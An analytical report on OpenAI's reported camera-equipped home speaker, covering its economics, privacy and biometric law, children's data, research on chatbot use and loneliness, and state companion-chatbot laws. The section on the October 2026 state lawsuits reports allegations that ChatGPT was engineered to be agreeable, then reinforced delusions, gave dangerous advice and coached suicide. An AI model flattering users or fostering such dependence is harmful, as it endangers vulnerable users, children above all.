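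Altman gave employees this goal when he wanted them to be excited about a purchase, so it is not a sales forecast. The goal may also cover the whole family of devices. Selling a $300 speaker to one user in twelve is a lot to expect, but reaching that share is less far-fetched with a range that includes earbuds or a phone.

At an assumed profit of $60 per device, OpenAI would need to sell about 108 million to earn back the $6.5 billion price of io, so even 100 million sales would fall short. Altman presumably expected more than profit from device sales, because the Journal also reported that he suggested the deal could add $1 trillion to OpenAI's value. Investors recently valued the whole company at $1.25 trillion, according to 박. An increase of $1 trillion would make sense only if devices became the main way people used AI and those people stayed with OpenAI for years.

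### Would owners subscribe?

Subscriptions are a more promising source of income than the devices. Three months of ChatGPT Plus costs $60, the same as the assumed profit on a speaker, although OpenAI has to cover the cost of running its models from that money. If all 12 million buyers became new Plus subscribers, they would pay $2.9 billion a year.

Not all buyers would be new subscribers, because the people most eager to buy an OpenAI speaker are probably paying for ChatGPT already. If a quarter of buyers were new subscribers, OpenAI would collect an extra $720 million a year. That equals the one-off profit on the speakers, but OpenAI would collect it again the following year.

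The device might help more by keeping existing subscribers, who would hesitate to switch to another chatbot if their speaker then stopped working properly. According to the Journal, Altman told staff that he and Ive had liked the idea of mailing new computers to ChatGPT subscribers, which suggests they thought of the hardware as part of a subscription from early on. Including the speaker in a subscription would make the profit on each one less important, if subscribers stayed long enough to cover its cost.

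### The case against

The $60 profit could easily disappear. The reported design looks expensive for a small speaker, and shops would want a share of the price. Amazon lost billions on its devices. The cost of running conversations could also use up the profit on a speaker within months unless its owner subscribed.

Memory chips have also become more expensive since late 2025, as data centres buy up the supply. OpenAI contributed to the increase by signing preliminary agreements in October 2025 for very large quantities of chips from Samsung and SK Hynix, the two main South Korean memory makers. Higher prices are unlikely to stop the project, because a speaker that does most of its processing in a data centre needs less memory than a phone. But a $15 rise in the cost of parts would remove a quarter of the assumed profit.

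Hardware also fits badly with the financial approach Friar described in January, which was to keep OpenAI's balance sheet light and commit money in stages as demand appeared. A device maker has to order parts months before it knows how many people will buy the product. Twelve million speakers at $240 each would cost $2.9 billion, some of it due before the first sale. OpenAI can afford that, but a large stock of unsold speakers would look bad in 2027, when it plans to go public.

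The most serious objection is that hardware would distract OpenAI's best people from working on models and business software. Business customers provided more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026), and OpenAI told Forlini that its annualised revenue from them had doubled in that quarter. Anthropic, its main rival for these customers, has been ahead in coding tools. The finances of the past two months strengthen this objection.

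The money involved is fairly small. If each of the 400 or so people in the hardware group cost $1 million a year, the total would be less than 1% of OpenAI's cash burn. Altman's attention is scarcer, because the group answers directly to him while he also deals with a disappointing model launch, a difficult funding round and a stock market listing. Speakers would also compete with business customers for computing power, which Friar called "the scarcest resource in AI".

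The slowdown can also be an argument for selling a device. If one poorly received model is enough to stop OpenAI's growth, the company needs another way to keep customers, and a device could provide one. But it would help mainly with consumers, since a programmer who prefers Anthropic's model at work will not switch back to OpenAI's just because they have a ChatGPT speaker at home.

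## What are the risks of a humanlike companion with a camera in the home?

The reported speaker could record people who never agreed to it, and some owners might come to depend on its company. Both risks are inferred from unnamed sources' descriptions of an unreleased product, as relayed by MacRumors and The Next Web. The described features include a camera, face recognition, access to email, a personality and unprompted advice, and OpenAI could still drop or limit any of them. The privacy risk depends most on whether the sensors run all day or only after a request, which is not publicly known.

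### What the speaker could capture

| Person | What the speaker could pick up | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Questions, arguments, bedtimes, medicines on a counter | Agrees to the terms once, then forgets the speaker is there |
| Child | Voice, face, homework, tantrums | Too young to give meaningful consent |
| Guest, cleaner or carer | Voice, face, time of arrival, a secret told over dinner | Has probably never seen the terms |

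A phone has a camera and microphones too, but it spends much of the day in a pocket or face down on a table, while a speaker on a kitchen counter has a steady view of one room. The speaker could also combine what it sees and hears with what it reads. A packet of pills seen by the camera and a hospital appointment in the owner's email might reveal an illness that neither would reveal alone.

Recordings could end up in the speaker's own storage, on OpenAI's servers, or with other services the owner has connected. Less obviously, their contents could end up in the assistant's memory. If the assistant notes that the owner's sister is getting divorced, the note could remain long after OpenAI has deleted the audio.

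Courts can order a company to hand over any data it keeps. US police generally need a warrant for the content of someone's conversations. In a civil case, such as a divorce, a judge can order a person to hand over records from their own account. Police in Arkansas sought recordings from an Amazon Echo after a man died at a house in 2015. Amazon resisted until the suspect agreed to release them, and prosecutors later dropped the charge.

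### Who has to agree to a recording?

US federal law allows a recording if one person in the conversation agrees to it. About a dozen states, including California, Washington and Florida, generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree. An owner who talks to the speaker has presumably agreed through its terms of use, but a friend chatting at the other end of the table has not. If the owner has left the room, perhaps nobody in the conversation has agreed.

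California law protects conversations that people reasonably expect to be private, and lets people sue for $5,000 per violation. Lights on the speaker would weaken a guest's claim, but only if the guest noticed them and knew what they meant. A company can also argue that it recorded someone by accident, since these laws mostly concern intentional recording. That defence would be harder to use for a device designed to listen without a wake phrase, like the one a Financial Times source described in 2025.

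In 2025 Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit alleging that Siri had recorded people who never meant to activate it. Apple denied wrongdoing, and the settlement did not resolve whether the recordings were illegal.

### Face recognition in Illinois

Illinois has the strictest US law on face data, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a company scans the geometry of someone's face or makes a voiceprint, it must tell them in writing what it is collecting and why, and get their written consent. People can sue for $1,000 over a careless violation and $5,000 over a deliberate or reckless one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under this law. An ordinary photograph doesn't count as face data, so a camera that only identified food probably wouldn't violate the law.

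The reported purchase feature is more of a problem because the speaker may have to scan guests' faces to distinguish them from the owner. OpenAI could easily get the owner's consent during setup, but not a guest's.

Two court rulings would help OpenAI. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court rejected a claim over Apple's Face ID because the face data stayed on the user's phone, under the user's control. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for Meta in a case about people who appeared in Facebook photographs but had no account. Facebook had turned their faces into strings of numbers to look for matches, but the court found those numbers could not identify anyone. OpenAI would have a decent defence if the speaker compared faces on the device and immediately discarded the ones it didn't recognise, but a much weaker one if the assistant stored the faces of regular visitors so that it could greet them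 by name.

Other companies have avoided the question by not offering face recognition in Illinois. Sony did not sell its Aibo robot dog, which recognises faces, in the state, and Google disabled familiar-face recognition on its home cameras there. OpenAI could sell the speaker in Illinois without face recognition, but it would then need another way to approve purchases.

### Children's data and the Alexa settlement

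The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the main federal law on children's data, requires online services to get a parent's verified consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, including recordings of the child's voice. A service doesn't need consent if it uses a recording only to carry out a spoken request and deletes it immediately afterwards. Updated rules, which companies had to follow by April 2026, added voiceprints and face templates to the protected information and barred companies from keeping children's data indefinitely.

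COPPA covers services aimed at children and services whose operators actually know they are dealing with a child. A general-purpose speaker isn't aimed at children, so its maker has some reason not to find out who is talking. But it would be hard for the maker not to know when the device's camera can capture a seven-year-old asking for a story and its assistant is supposed to become an expert on the household.

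Amazon knew children were using Alexa because parents had set up profiles for them. In May 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. The agencies alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, kept written transcripts even after parents asked it to delete the recordings, and used the retained data to improve Alexa. Amazon disagreed with the claims and denied breaking the law.

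The payment equaled only about 23 minutes of Amazon's 2023 sales. The other terms probably mattered more. Amazon had to delete inactive child profiles and certain recordings and location data, and it could not develop products with data that parents had asked it to delete. It also had to tell users about the case and their data controls. On the same day, Amazon's camera company Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million over allegations, including that an employee had watched thousands of videos of women in their bedrooms and bathrooms.

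Families could not see much of what Amazon allegedly did wrong. Parents who pressed a delete button had no way of knowing that a transcript remained. OpenAI's speaker could raise the same problem with more kinds of data, since deleting a video might not delete what the assistant had inferred from it.

### What safeguards could and could not do

OpenAI has not said which protections the speaker will have. Four are common on existing products or easy to add.

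| Safeguard | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Processing on the device | Keeps raw sound and pictures off OpenAI's servers | Hard questions, and any notes the device sends about what it senses |
| Physical shutter | Blocks the camera even if someone hacks the speaker | Everything the microphones hear |
| Visible lights | Warn people in the room | People in the next room, blind people, guests who don't know what the lights mean |
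| Deletion | Limits what a later leak or court order can reach | Copies, conclusions in the assistant's memory, and data under a court order |

The maker can also withdraw a safeguard that depends on software. Some Echo owners could use their speakers without sending recordings to Amazon until March 2025, when the company removed that option as it prepared to launch Alexa+. People can also have recording lights disabled. 404 Media reported in 2025 that a hobbyist was charging about $60 to do this to Meta's smart glasses.

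OpenAI has already had to keep chats that its users deleted. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered it to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including those it would normally have erased within 30 days, for a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others. OpenAI objected, and its obligation to preserve new conversations ended that September. The court later required it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Even a careful company can be ordered to keep data it promised to delete, so data it never collects is much safer.

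A shutter is the best of the four for guests, because they can see at a glance whether it is closed. A switch that physically disconnects the microphones would complement it. Using both would disable much of what makes the speaker useful, because the assistant would receive no video or sound. Owners who want proactive help will probably leave the camera uncovered and the microphones connected.

### Does talking to a chatbot make people lonelier?

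*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports the most relevant experiment on attachment. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive. They also assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

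Participants filled in questionnaires on four outcomes, including emotional dependence (feeling a need for the chatbot and being distressed without it) and problematic use (compulsive use that causes harm elsewhere in life).

| Outcome | Scale | Voice compared with text, for the same daily use | People who used ChatGPT longer each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | Slightly lower | Were lonelier |
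| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | No clear difference | Socialised less |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | Lower | Were more dependent |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | Slightly lower | Had more of it |

The differences between voice and text were small. For loneliness, the regression coefficients were -0.04 for the neutral voice and -0.03 for the engaging one. The advantage of voice faded with longer use. Among the heaviest users, those with the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than those who typed.

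The results on daily use don't prove that talking to ChatGPT more made people lonelier. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the voices but not how many minutes people used them, so people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked to ChatGPT more. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps but can't rule this out.

The good news about voice comes from comparing people at equal minutes of use, which would miss any harm a pleasant voice does by making people talk longer. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those who typed. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain why participants ended the month slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable.

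Fang and colleagues found that, among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence than open-ended ones, so OpenAI can't assume that a speaker for busy people is safe just because they mostly ask it practical questions. People who saw the chatbot as a friend were more dependent on it and socialised less, although it is unclear which came first. Automated classifiers flagged about 14% of the engaging voice's messages as ignoring a user's boundaries, compared with 3% for text. Fang and colleagues suggest that the voice system may have cut people off before they finished a thought, which GPT-Live should do less often.

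The study is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's wish to make the speaker seem alive. A warmer voice did not produce worse results than a flat one, and in heavy use the flat voice looked worse. But ChatGPT in this trial had no body or camera, and the participants started every conversation. They used it for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, with a maximum of about 28, so the trial did not cover anyone who would talk to a speaker for an hour a day.

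There is little newer evidence on voice. OpenAI tested GPT-Live in July 2026 and got mixed results on emotional reliance, but it graded the model's replies to difficult prompts and did not track what happened to people over time. No trial published in 2026 appears to have followed households living with a moving, talking assistant built on a current model. Such a trial would need to last for months and include a comparison group without the device. Ideally, it would also randomly vary how often the assistant starts a conversation.

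### The case for having one

A talking companion could help some people. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person. Relief after a short conversation doesn't rule out harm from heavy use.

ElliQ, the moving companion for older adults, is closer to OpenAI's reported design. New York State's Office for the Aging gave it to hundreds of older residents and in 2023 reported a 95% reduction in loneliness. Such a large reduction is hard to accept without more evidence, because it was based on users' own reports and had no comparison group. It suggests that many users liked having ElliQ, though, and for those living alone the realistic alternative may have been television.

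Access for disabled people is a stronger argument. Someone with a severe tremor may find a touchscreen almost unusable, and someone who reads with difficulty may avoid typing. The camera could be the best part of the product for a blind owner. Be My Eyes, an app that has used OpenAI's models since 2023, already describes photographs to blind people, and a speaker with a camera could read the label on a tin without anyone having to find and aim a phone. Removing the camera would protect guests but make the speaker much less useful to blind owners. A device without a screen would, however, shut out many deaf people and some people with speech impairments, unless OpenAI offered an alternative on a phone.

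The claim that the speaker would reduce phone use is mostly a hope. Smart speakers have been common for a decade without any obvious fall in phone use, and an owner who has to approve actions on a phone would still be picking it up. Asking a speaker about the weather instead of checking a phone could plausibly save someone from half an hour of scrolling, though.

### The October 2026 lawsuits

States are already suing OpenAI over some ChatGPT behaviour that would also matter in a companion. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state's courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping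 people plan violence. Iowa's attorney general accused ChatGPT of coaching people to commit suicide while "pretending to be their fake friend".

Phillips (2026) reported in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* that the states' lawsuits against OpenAI rest on state consumer protection laws. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Florida had sued in June, and British Columbia in September.

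OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards and parental controls. The states' claims are still allegations.

The lawsuits concern ChatGPT, according to coverage of them, but consumer protection law generally applies to unfair or deceptive conduct whatever the product. A state could bring much the same case if OpenAI advertised the speaker as safe for families and it was not. The argument about engineered friendliness would, if anything, be easier to make against the speaker, because its defining feature is reportedly its personality. Making a pleasant product isn't illegal, so states would still have to connect that friendliness to deception or harm.

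### Would companion-chatbot laws cover a speaker?

Whether these laws would cover the speaker depends on the state. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). By September, 12 states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists New York, California and Hawaii as the states where the laws already applied, with the other nine to follow in 2027. All 12 laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

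California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a person's "social needs", including by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. It exempts a stand-alone speaker with a voice assistant only if the device does not sustain a relationship or produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) compares the bill with the laws of Washington and Oregon.

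| | California | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Exemption for speakers | Only without a lasting relationship or likely emotional responses | Same as California | No such condition |
| Would it cover OpenAI's speaker? | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| Reminders to users known to be minors | Every three hours | At the start, then every hour | Every three hours |

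Law firms have summarised the California exemption differently. Bass, Berry & Sims says that stand-alone devices that process voice commands "are not covered". Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) is closer to the law's text because it includes the exemption's conditions. An Echo that sets timers would be exempt on either reading. A speaker that remembers its owner, reads their email and moves to seem alive would have trouble meeting the conditions.

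OpenAI could argue that the speaker is a productivity tool, which is reportedly how people inside the company describe it. California exempts some bots that people use only for productivity, but the speaker may not qualify because it also plays music and makes conversation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warned that compliance with California's law may depend on subjective interpretations.

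Oregon's definition of an AI companion includes remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. That could easily describe the reported speaker, but Oregon exempts voice-assistant speakers altogether. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* describes the state's rule against simulating emotional dependence with minors. Given the exemption, this rule would protect a teenager using ChatGPT on a phone but probably not one talking to the speaker.

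Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader definitions that cover bots simulating human conversation through text, audio or video, according to Tobey and colleagues. A speaker would meet those definitions unless one of the states' narrower exceptions applied.

Some of the rules are also poorly suited to a speaker. Legislators seem to have written them for long sessions on a phone, but people use a speaker in short bursts. A child who talks to it for two minutes at a time might never reach the three hours that trigger a reminder to take a break, and Gluck notes that California's law doesn't explain how long a pause resets the count. Washington requires a disclosure at the beginning of every interaction. If read literally, this rule could require the speaker to announce that it is an AI each time someone asks it a quick question.

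### Adam's Law and the shared kitchen

California has since gone further to protect children. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law. It defines a companion chatbot as the 2025 act does, so it would probably cover the speaker too.

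Most of the bill's requirements start on 1 July 2027. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), a chatbot's default settings for anyone under 18 must turn off its memory of past conversations, with some flexibility for those aged 16 and over. They must also limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to a child that it is conscious or has emotions, flattering the child excessively, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The text restricts what the chatbot says, so it might allow parts that move in a lifelike way, even though they could also give a young child the impression that the chatbot is conscious or has emotions.

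The law also requires the company to keep some records for at least three years. This applies when a child's conversation indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it, and the company has identified an imminent threat or knows that harm occurred. The rule is sensible for investigating a death, but it means a family could not have everything erased on request.

To apply any of these settings, OpenAI has to know when a child is talking. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* explains that the law relies on an age signal from the device or app store, which works reasonably well for a phone with one owner. On a shared speaker, though, the signal might describe the parent who set it up. Illinois has a similar problem, since one version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill defines the signal as the age bracket of a device's "primary user". EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, reported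 in *Illinois Governor Signs Age-Appropriate Design Code into Law* (2026) that the state adopted device-level age checks in July.

OpenAI could have the speaker recognise each family member by voice or face. That would let the company enforce a child's time limit, but it would require the biometric data that Illinois and COPPA restrict. OpenAI could instead treat every user as a child until it knows otherwise, as California allows. The speaker would then retain no memory of conversations by default and stop responding after two hours of use a day, and adults would have to prove their age to get the assistant that OpenAI reportedly wants to sell.
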